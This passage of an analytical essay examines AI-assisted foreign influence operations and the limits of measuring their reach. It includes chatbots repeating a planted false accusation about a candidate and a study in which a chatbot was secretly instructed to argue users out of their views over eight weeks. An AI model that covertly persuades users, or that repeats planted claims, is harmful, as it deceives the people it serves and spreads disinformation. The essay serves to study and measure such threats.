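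The ratings make the difference look somewhat larger than the evidence does. An article qualifies for Category Four if a mainstream outlet publishes it, even if few people read it. A publication's Facebook followers don't all read every article. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) points out that some of the articles appeared in the community section of Daily Kos, a progressive American site, where anyone can post without an editor's approval. Other articles were harder to place, including at least 21 by four of the invented authors in the Middle East Monitor, a British publication.

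An operator can also select readers by trait by choosing a particular publication. Daily Kos, for example, attracts American progressives, and a religious magazine could reach members of a particular faith. Because readers choose the publication themselves, the operator does not need to infer their beliefs, but cannot divide them any further.

The Russian operation, Dark Clark, reached further and used AI less. Its operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. In one report, they claimed to have emailed schools in Lima in May 2026 while posing as the regional education authority. The emails told the schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one school had held such an event. A Polish outlet picked up the story, and a far-right Polish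 member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera.

The Bandera story reached a national audience without any individual targeting. Bandera matters to many Poles far more than to most Peruvians, so the choice of subject helped the story reach Polish readers. OpenAI rated Dark Clark Category Five, its first case at that level, because of the politician's response. The rating is weak evidence of how many people saw the story. The operators took credit for events they had not caused, so their reports are poor evidence except where outside coverage supports them.

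Dark Clark also used a slower method. Its operators, using the invented name Mia Clark, ran a research centre on relations between India and Latin America and paid local researchers who did not know they were working for Russians. The centre produced more than 60 articles, according to Lautman (2026) in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, and much of this was the researchers' original work. The centre could become a credible source for later propaganda, but it relied far more on paid researchers than on an AI model.

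### Chatbots that repeat planted claims

Many chatbots search the web before they answer. If the results include an operator's false claim, the chatbot may repeat it to someone who has never seen the original. This is most likely in the first hours after a claim appears, when nobody has published a rebuttal. Researchers call this shortage of reliable information a data void.

On 20 October 2026, a day after early voting in the American midterm elections began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. Researchers linked it to Storm-1516, a Russian group known for fake whistleblower videos. More than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, until X suspended the account that posted it. The next morning, the monitoring company NewsGuard asked several AI products about the accusation. Google's Gemini and AI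 Overview and Microsoft's Copilot all repeated the false claim, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. AI Overview cited pages that did not mention the accusation.

A chatbot's answer may carry more authority than an anonymous post, but it is unclear how many people received one, because NewsGuard tested how chatbots would reply, not how many voters asked them. The 850,000 views were on X and do not include any contribution from chatbots. It is also unclear whether Storm-1516 was trying to influence chatbots or simply benefited from the way they search.

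A claim planted for a chatbot to repeat mainly reaches people who ask a question that brings it up. An operator can plant material in Polish or about a Texan candidate and expect the people who ask to be mostly Poles or Texans. But the operator cannot make anyone ask, or show Catholics and Protestants different answers unless their questions differ.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

An operator who controlled the chatbot could shape its answers directly, without waiting for it to find a planted page. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how much influence that control gives. They built their own chatbot, with web search and a phone app, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After participants had used it for four weeks, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them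 into three groups.

For eight weeks, one group used a version with secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. The instructions were to raise the subject only where it fitted naturally, and at most once in a conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary version. At the end, one of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

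| Result | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for payments of $1,500 a month | 1 point | 21 points |
| 95% confidence interval for that change | −1.6 to 3.7 points | 16.9 to 24.9 points |
| Typical length of the passages about basic income | 54 words per conversation | 212 words |

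The open conversation shifted opinion about ten times as far as the covert arguments did, partly because the covert arguments often never reached people. Only 60% of the covert group ever had a conversation that mentioned basic income, although the researchers had expected nearly everyone to have one. After five weeks, only about a third had done so. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home screen. They estimate that reaching 60% without these additions would have taken another 11 weeks. They had also paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week, so the arguments would probably reach fewer people in ordinary use.

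Exposure explains only part of the gap, however. Being assigned to the covert group raised the chance of hearing the intended argument at least once by 51 percentage points. A simple correction for the people it missed is therefore

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.067

Velez and colleagues report 0.068. Reaching everybody would have roughly doubled the average effect, but it would still have been less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. Participants whose earlier chats offered the most openings heard more than twice as many arguments as those whose chats offered the fewest, but their opinions shifted no further.

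The arguments were probably too slight. A couple of sentences about basic income in a chat about household bills are likely to persuade less than a conversation on the subject, in which the chatbot can answer objections. Some of the effect may also have worn off before the final survey. In a separate test, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that favoured it, and the shift in participants' views fell from 0.168 standard deviations to 0.101 over three weeks.

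Participants in the covert persuasion group were slightly more likely than those with the ordinary chatbot to think that their chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it. Raising the subject more often would have delivered the message more reliably but made the persuasion easier to notice.

The researchers chose basic income partly because it comes up easily. On the platform, 1.8% of conversations involved economic problems and 4.5% involved everyday money and work, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion. Even among Claude's users in the United States, only about 0.51% of conversations in the last week of September 2026 were about elections or voting. A message aimed at a small religious group would probably fit naturally into even fewer conversations, except among people who discuss their faith with a chatbot.

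The experiment by Velez and colleagues shows that even someone who controls a familiar chatbot for two months cannot count on using it to deliver a political message discreetly. The chatbot took each person's existing opinion into account, but the study did not compare messages tailored to nationality or religion with general ones, and all the participants were American voters. It also did not cover operators who can only plant claims on the web.

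### Wide reach and fine selection seldom go together

The table compares the routes. The audience figures measure different things, so they give only a rough sense of scale.

| Route | What the operator can select by | Audience recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Radio Lengo Songo | Place and language | Daily broadcasts, with no listening figures |
| Bogus Bylines articles | Publication and subject | One outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers |
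| Talarico video on X | Subject, with little control over who shares it | More than 850,000 views in a day |
| Chatbots repeating the Talarico claim | Subject and language of the question | Unknown |
| Doppelganger advertisements | Country, interests and predicted clicks | About 123,000 clicks |
| Fake accounts commenting in Kenya | Hashtag and subject | No sign of a genuine audience |
| Impersonated activist on Telegram | Individual contacts | More than 30 people in one mailing |

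Broadcasters and publications have large audiences because they offer something to many kinds of people. An operator who reaches people through them usually has to address the whole audience at once, which rules out some of the most manipulative forms of tailoring. The Internet Research Agency could give Muslims and conservatives opposite messages on separate pages, but a radio station that broadcast both in the same evening would lose the trust of both groups.

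Advertising is the main exception to the trade-off between reach and selection, since a platform can reach millions of people and still choose among them individually. But the operator pays for each result, leaves payment records and faces legal limits on selecting people by belief. A large network of pages, each with its own following, could also do both, as the Internet Research Agency's did, but it takes months to build.

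A model can write a different version of a message for each of a thousand groups, but an operator who can reach them only through an FM station needs just one version. The ability to rewrite messages cheaply is most valuable on channels that can send different messages to different groups. The clearest successes among recent operations mostly used other channels.

### Whether delivery is now the limit

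Delivery is an operator's main limit if it would gain more from a better route to its audience than from more or better text. This was almost certainly true of LKM Company, which had nearly 9,000 articles but few readers, so another 9,000 would probably have achieved little. The price of Doppelganger's clicks and the failure of the comments in Bogus Bylines also suggest that delivery was the main limit.

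But better writing can also help a message reach its audience. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that AI helped the Iranian operators produce language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which would have been much harder for a similar operation a few years ago. Editors reject clumsy prose far more readily than social media platforms do.

Operators who already own a channel are limited instead by how much material they can produce for it. The Russian state outlets had editors, frequencies and followers before they had Claude, but they still needed enough to publish. According to Anthropic, Claude let a single employee produce far more than one person could alone. Nimmo's claim therefore fits an operator without an audience much better than a government with a television network. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, even the people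 whom the covert arguments reached hardly changed their minds, and it is harder to get someone to spend several minutes on an argument than to get a sentence onto their screen.

### What autonomous agents could change

Much of the work of delivering messages is slow and repetitive, such as keeping accounts active, answering replies, joining groups and writing to editors. Autonomous agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. They might make delivery cheaper, just as models made articles cheaper, because the work is largely reading and writing.

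Some operations have begun to automate production and posting. The MEK-aligned operators shared an agent platform whose long-term memory files held approved sources, banned words and rules for managing accounts. It could keep producing content without someone directing each session. In the operation aimed at rural Bangladesh, a script scheduled YouTube videos a month ahead. Neither system is known to have built a large genuine audience by itself.

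Agents could make the biggest difference in private conversations. Suppose only one stranger in 100 replies to an opening message. A human operator would spend most of the day writing to people who never answer. An agent that sent each of the 100 a 50-token message would use 5,000 tokens, which cost 5 cents at the mid-range price used earlier. It could then hold a full conversation with the person who replied, and full conversations shifted opinion most in the study by Velez and colleagues. The participants in that study had agreed to take part and were paid, however, so a stranger who can leave at any moment may be harder to persuade.

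Agents would not remove the other obstacles. Platforms can limit how many strangers an account may contact and can suspend accounts that send too many messages, although X acted against the Talarico video only after hundreds of thousands of people had seen it. If seven invented journalists became 700, editors would receive far more submissions for the same number of pages, and more editors would probably start checking who wrote them. People also have limited time for conversation, and agents compete with each other for it. Agents are therefore likely to help most when an operator needs only a few dozen replies from carefully chosen people, and least when it needs the attention of a whole country.

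## What measurement of real operations can and cannot show

Most evidence about delivery comes from counts of posts, views and shares. These counts suit operations that try to reach as many people as possible, but they can mislead when an operator wants to reach only a few hundred particular people.

The table compares two invented operations that oppose a trade agreement. One posts a video for a whole country. The other writes separately to each of the 400 delegates of a farmers' union that is about to vote on the agreement.

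| Measure | Video for a whole country | Messages to 400 delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 video | 400 messages |
| Views | 1,000,000, of which 900,000 are automated | 320 |
| Breakout Scale | Category Two | Category One |
| Intended audience exposed | Unknown | 320 of 400 |
| Change in attitude | None | 3 points out of 100 among those who read the message |
| Change in behaviour | None | 10 delegates switch sides, which reverses the union's decision |

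An outside investigator can usually see only an operation's output, views and spread. Judged by views and spread, the video looks like the much more serious operation, although it changed nothing.

### Output, views and spread

The number of posts an operation produces has never shown how many people read them, and it now shows little about the operator's money or staff. It used to be a rough guide to those resources because somebody had to write every post, but at the model prices given earlier, 30,000 unchecked texts cost $150.

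Operators can manufacture views too. Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, a pro-Russian network called Matryoshka posted AI-generated videos in which fake versions of Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher urged people not to vote for Democrats. *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026), a summary by the Russian news outlet Meduza of a Bloomberg investigation into such posts, reports that a clip could collect up to 200,000 views in its first hour and then no more, with almost no likes or reposts. Views from real audiences rarely stop so abruptly with so little engagement.

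Anthropic found that the dashboard of the platform aimed at Malaysia let users choose how many artificial views each target should receive, and then displayed views as results. Companies that sell influence have a motive to inflate their figures, since clients can seldom check them. Employees have a similar motive, and Dark Clark's operators exaggerated in their reports to superiors.

Even genuine views need correcting before they show how many of the intended people saw a message:

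people reached = views × genuine share × share from the target group / views per person

Outsiders rarely know what share of a video's views are genuine, what share of those come from the intended audience, or how many times each viewer watched. Suppose a video meant for Texans has 1.3 million views. If 80% of the views are genuine, 10% of those come from Texas and each viewer watched twice, the video reached 52,000 Texans. If 30% are genuine, 5% of those come from Texas and each viewer watched three times, it reached 6,500.

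Likes and shares helped expose Matryoshka's fake views, but they are a poor measure of whether targeted messages persuade people. Someone who changes their mind after a private conversation has no reason to like or share anything.

The Breakout Scale avoids some of these problems because it rates operations by how far their content spreads, regardless of view count. But investigators still have to decide what counts as spreading. Anthropic rated the Malaysian platform Category Two and the operation aimed at rural Bangladesh Category Three, though it found no evidence that either reached a wider audience. A difference of one category between two operations may therefore not mean much.

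For a targeted operation, a better measure would be the share of its targets who saw the message, such as the 320 of 400 delegates. Calculating it requires the operator's list of targets and a record of who saw the message, and investigators seldom have both.

### Who can see an operation

AI companies are the most likely to have a list of an operation's intended audiences, because operators describe those audiences when they ask a model for help. But once an operation goes live, Anthropic depends on public reporting, open-source research and data from other companies to follow it. In the Bangladeshi case, it could count the operator's headlines but not identify all the channels that published them.

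Social media platforms, by contrast, can record which accounts saw a post, but they don't see the prompt that produced it or the name of the segment it was for. Two differently worded posts might be a careful attempt to persuade two religious groups, or the result of running one prompt twice.

Some operations are hard for anyone to detect. An operator that runs an open-weight model on its own computers leaves no record with an AI company. GoLaxy's public platform, for example, uses DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can download. If the operator also sends its messages through an encrypted app, the app's owner cannot read them. This combination suits narrow targeting particularly well, so highly targeted operations may be the least likely to be discovered.

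Investigators also influence the results they report. Anthropic found that most of the content it discovered drew little or no authentic engagement, but it had stopped several operations before they could build an audience, so those cases do not show that the operations would have failed. Chance also affects which operations investigators find. A tip from outside investigators first led Anthropic to the operation behind Radio Lengo Songo, which was among those with the widest reach.

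Statisticians can sometimes estimate how many cases two incomplete lists have missed. Suppose AI companies find 30 operations, platforms find 40, and 12 are on both lists. The AI companies have found 12 of the platforms' 40, or 30%. If they find 30% of all operations, their own 30 imply a total of

30 × 40 / 12 = 100

The two lists contain 58 different operations, so an estimated total of 100 would leave another 42 undiscovered. This method only works if the lists are independent. AI companies and platforms share leads, which increases the overlap between their lists and makes the estimate too low. The estimate also leaves out any operation that neither side could have found.

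### The European Union's count of incidents

EEAS (2026) is the annual threat report of the European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service. Its analysts counted 540 incidents of foreign information manipulation in 2025. They found AI in 147 of these (27%), up 259% from 41 a year earlier.

The service defines an incident as an action that one or more actors carry out with intent to deceive, and a campaign can contain several incidents. The analysts recorded about 43,000 pieces of content in 2025, or roughly 80 per incident. They could raise the number of incidents by splitting a campaign into ten, or lower it by counting the campaign as one.

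The total also depends on where analysts look. The EEAS says that its data is a selective sample, not a representative one, and that its monitoring does not cover every region or language. The newer total is 28% lower than the 750 incidents in an earlier edition, EEAS (2024), which covered the 12 months to November 2023. The EEAS does not conclude that foreign manipulation fell over those roughly two years, and it describes attacks in 2025 as more frequent and more intense.

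Its figures for platforms have the same weakness. X accounted for 88% of the recorded content, which the EEAS attributes partly to networks of fake accounts and partly to easier access to X's data. Most other large platforms restrict outsiders' access to such data. An operation that moved from X to closed Facebook groups might therefore seem to shrink.

The 259% increase is also hard to interpret because analysts can count AI use only when they recognise it. Suppose AI featured in 200 incidents in each year. If analysts recognised it in 20.5% of those incidents in 2024 and 73.5% in 2025, they would have counted 41 and then 147, even though operators had not changed their behaviour.

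That is an extreme case, and much of the increase is probably real. AI companies have also been finding operators who use their models routinely, and the EEAS says voice cloning and synthetic video, recently experimental, are now standard techniques. The true number could be higher than 147, since a well-translated paragraph is much harder to recognise as AI-generated than a clumsy video. Chatbots are little help with this. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests by the Brennan Center, an American policy institute, in which most chatbots failed to identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had created the material themselves.

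A yes-or-no label also doesn't record how much AI an incident involved. If each incident had 80 pieces of content and AI had produced only 0.4% of all content, scattered at random, then 1 − 0.996⁸⁰ ≈ 27% of incidents would still contain at least one AI-generated piece. AI content actually clusters in particular operations, so its share of all content must be larger than 0.4% to reach the same 27% of incidents, but the number of incidents can't show how much larger.

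The count also doesn't measure targeting. The EEAS judges that operators mostly used AI to keep up a steady flow of content, aiming for "not precision but presence". In the same report, it finds that Russian operations rely heavily on tailoring to specific audiences. Both findings could be right if people choose the audiences and use AI to produce content in volume.

### Following identified people

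To learn whether an operation changed anyone's mind, researchers need to know who saw it and what those people thought before and afterwards. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency Foreign Influence Campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) combines such data for the 2016 US election. The polling company YouGov surveyed American Twitter users in April and October 2016 and again just after the vote. Respondents also shared their Twitter account details (New York University, *Exposure to Russian Twitter campaigns in 2016 presidential race*, 2023), so the researchers could compare each person's likely exposure to the Internet Research Agency's posts with changes in their attitudes and with how they reported voting.

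Trinity College Dublin's *Voting behaviour and exposure to Russian Twitter campaigns during 2016 US election* reports that 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposures, and that strong Republicans were exposed to about nine times as many posts as Democrats or independents. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting.

This is much better evidence than a count of views, because it concerns real people whom a real operation reached without telling them. It suggests that the agency's tweets are unlikely to have had a large effect on typical users. A small effect, or one limited to a few people, is harder to rule out. If 1% of a panel of 1,500 received most of the exposure, that group would be only 15 people, too few to study separately. Even if half of such a panel had seen the posts and half had not, the researchers could reliably have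 detected only a difference of at least about 7 percentage points in vote share, by the method explained below.

Exposure was also concentrated among strong Republicans, many of whom would have voted for Trump anyway, so the posts had few of their votes to change. Researchers can compare people of the same party, but Republicans exposed to the agency's accounts may have differed from other Republicans in ways that no survey recorded. The study measured potential exposure, so it includes posts that people scrolled past.

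The result is weakest as evidence about targeting. The study covered only Twitter, but the agency also targeted its segments on Facebook and Instagram. It aimed more Facebook advertisements at African Americans than at any other segment, and a representative panel of 1,500 Americans would include fewer than 200 of them. If the agency had persuaded some of them not to vote, the effect could easily have been too small to see in the average for the whole panel. The researchers caution that the Russian campaign may have had effects they did not measure.

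### Foreign AI content in the 2026 midterms

Ten years later, there was again good evidence that Russian operators had tried to influence an American election. In October 2026, two senior Democrats in Congress, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, told reporters about a classified intelligence assessment. Matishak (2026) reports in *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms* that Russia was trying to harm their party and weaken confidence in the vote. China, Iran and North Korea were also running influence efforts, but no country was trying to break into voting systems.

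Himes and Warner had a partisan interest in this message, and outsiders cannot read the assessment. But independent researchers also linked some of the videos to Russia. According to MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026), Darren Linvill found that accounts sharing the new videos had previously shared material from Storm-1516, the network behind the false accusation against James Talarico. Another video used a former intern's name and photograph to attack Sherrod Brown, the Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio. The former intern told the Associated Press that the claims attributed to her were "completely made up".

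Hany Farid, who studies deepfakes at Dartmouth College, thought AI had probably generated the Talarico video but called the one about Brown a "fairly low-tech fake".

The videos' reach is uncertain. Meduza reports more than 1.3 million views for one post about Talarico, compared with the 850,000 recorded in the first day. That figure excludes copies, some of which had hundreds of shares a week later, after X had removed the original posts. It may include automated views, and it doesn't show how many viewers could vote in Texas. Each video targeted a state through its choice of candidate, but neither Meduza nor MPR News describes separate versions for groups of voters within that state.

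*AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) mainly covers campaigns' own use of AI, so the claim in its title can't be assumed to apply to foreign operations. Talarico's win does not show that the AI fakes had no effect, because he might have won by more without them, and a loss would not have shown that they worked.

Fewer people may also have been able to notice foreign activity. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that cooperation between the federal government and its state and industry partners had weakened before the vote. The federal cybersecurity agency, which had publicly identified some Russian videos in earlier elections, did not respond when the Associated Press asked about these. Fewer official warnings than in 2024 would therefore be poor evidence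 of less interference.

By late November, the public evidence showed that the videos existed and that Russia was probably behind them. The evidence on how many voters saw them was much weaker, and none of these reports measures a change in anyone's vote.

### How many people a test needs

Two groups of voters will differ slightly by chance even if a message has no effect. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which they call 80% power, and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm. With two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is

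n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / δ² ≈ 15.7 σ² / δ²

Here δ is the difference to be detected and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a vote split evenly between two sides, σ is 0.5. Detecting a change of one percentage point therefore takes 15.7 × 0.25 / 0.0001, or about 39,200 people per group.

The main estimate of the gain from tailoring was 0.43 points on a 100-point scale. If opinions on that scale have a standard deviation of 25, detecting that gain would take about 53,000 people per group.

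Asking people for their opinions beforehand reduces the number of people a test needs, because researchers can then allow for much of the variation between individuals. If the earlier and later answers correlate at r, the required number is multiplied by 1 − r². Incomplete exposure increases the number. If only a tenth of a group sees the message, the average change is a tenth as large, and the test needs 100 times as many people.

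| What the test has to detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| One-point change in a 50% vote share | 39,200 |
| The same change among those exposed, when one person in ten sees the message | 3.9 million |
| Tailoring gain of 0.43 points | 53,000 |
| The same gain, with earlier opinions measured (r = 0.8) | 19,100 |
| The same gain without earlier opinions, when half the people see the message | 212,000 |
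| A difference of 0.43 points between the tailoring gains of two equally large segments | 212,000 |

Operators would also need a large sample to measure the effect of tailoring. Detecting a gain of 0.43 points would take about 106,000 readers across two groups if the operators had no record of those readers' earlier opinions. Doppelganger's advertisements drew about 123,000 clicks, so its operators would have had to survey nearly everyone who clicked. Few operators can know whether their tailoring works, and some probably pay for it without evidence that it does.

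A narrow segment may have too few people for any test to detect the gain from tailoring. If researchers split a segment of 500 people into two groups of 250, they could reliably detect only a shift of at least about 6.3 points, or 3.8 with a good earlier measurement. Even in the better case, the gain from tailoring would have to be around nine times the main estimate to be detected. Researchers could combine many small segments to estimate the average gain, but they would learn little about any one segment.

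### A study that could isolate AI targeting

The experiments described earlier mostly showed people messages directly, while researchers studying real operations could not control who saw them. A study of AI targeting would need to randomly assign who sees the messages and deliver them the way people ordinarily receive them.

A platform could recruit users who agree to see experimental messages about a local policy at some point in the coming months. Researchers would first ask for their opinions, then randomly assign each person to receive no message, a general message or a tailored one. People would write half the messages and a model would write the rest. For the tailored messages, the writers would rely on traits inferred by software, as real operators do, and the researchers would check those inferences against participants' own answers. The platform would place the messages in participants'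 normal feeds and record who saw them. A separate survey some weeks later would measure opinions again.

The quantity of interest is the difference between two gains:

(AI tailored − AI general) − (human tailored − human general)

Each term is the average shift in opinion compared with people who received nothing. Without the general messages, the study could not separate the effect of tailoring from the effect of good writing. Salvi and colleagues' 81.2% figure has this problem. Because the formula combines four averages, detecting a difference of 0.43 points takes about 106,000 people for each kind of message, or about 424,000 in total. A good earlier measurement would reduce the total to about 153,000. Both totals assume that everyone sees their message.

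A fair comparison could also give the human writers and the model the same budget rather than the same number of messages, because a model's main advantage is its low cost. The model might then do better by covering many more segments, even if each of its messages were slightly worse.

Sharing would complicate the results, since someone who received a tailored message might forward it to someone who was supposed to receive nothing. Researchers could assign whole communities instead of individuals, but members of a community tend to think alike, so each extra member adds less information. The required sample grows by a factor of

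1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the size of each community and ρ measures how similar its members' opinions are. With communities of 50 people and a ρ of only 0.02, the sample has to be almost twice as large.

Behaviour would be harder to measure than opinion. American voter records show whether a person voted but not for whom, so researchers could check turnout but would have to rely on people's own reports of their choices. Researchers would also need exposure records, which only the platform could supply, and the EEAS found that most large platforms restrict such data. Even with those records, they would need participants' permission to link them to survey answers.

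A realistic experiment would also mean deceiving people about politics based on their inferred religion or beliefs. The eight-week chatbot experiment hid its persuasive instructions from recruited users, but it used an ordinary policy question. An ethical study would have to leave out invented scandals and messages telling particular groups not to vote, two of the tactics that make real operations worrying. People who agree to take part may also be more trusting than those who refuse, or more alert to persuasion.

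Researchers could study past operations without exposing anyone to new propaganda. A platform that unknowingly sold advertisements to a covert operator may still have records of the auctions that the operator narrowly won and narrowly lost. The users in those auctions should be very similar, except that some saw the operator's advertisement and others saw another bidder's. If 6,000 people from each group answered a survey, researchers could detect a difference of about 1.3 points. They could therefore detect a total effect as large as those in many of the persuasion experiments, though briefly seeing one advertisement probably has less effect than reading a 200-word message. A gain of 0.43 points from tailoring would still be too small to detect.
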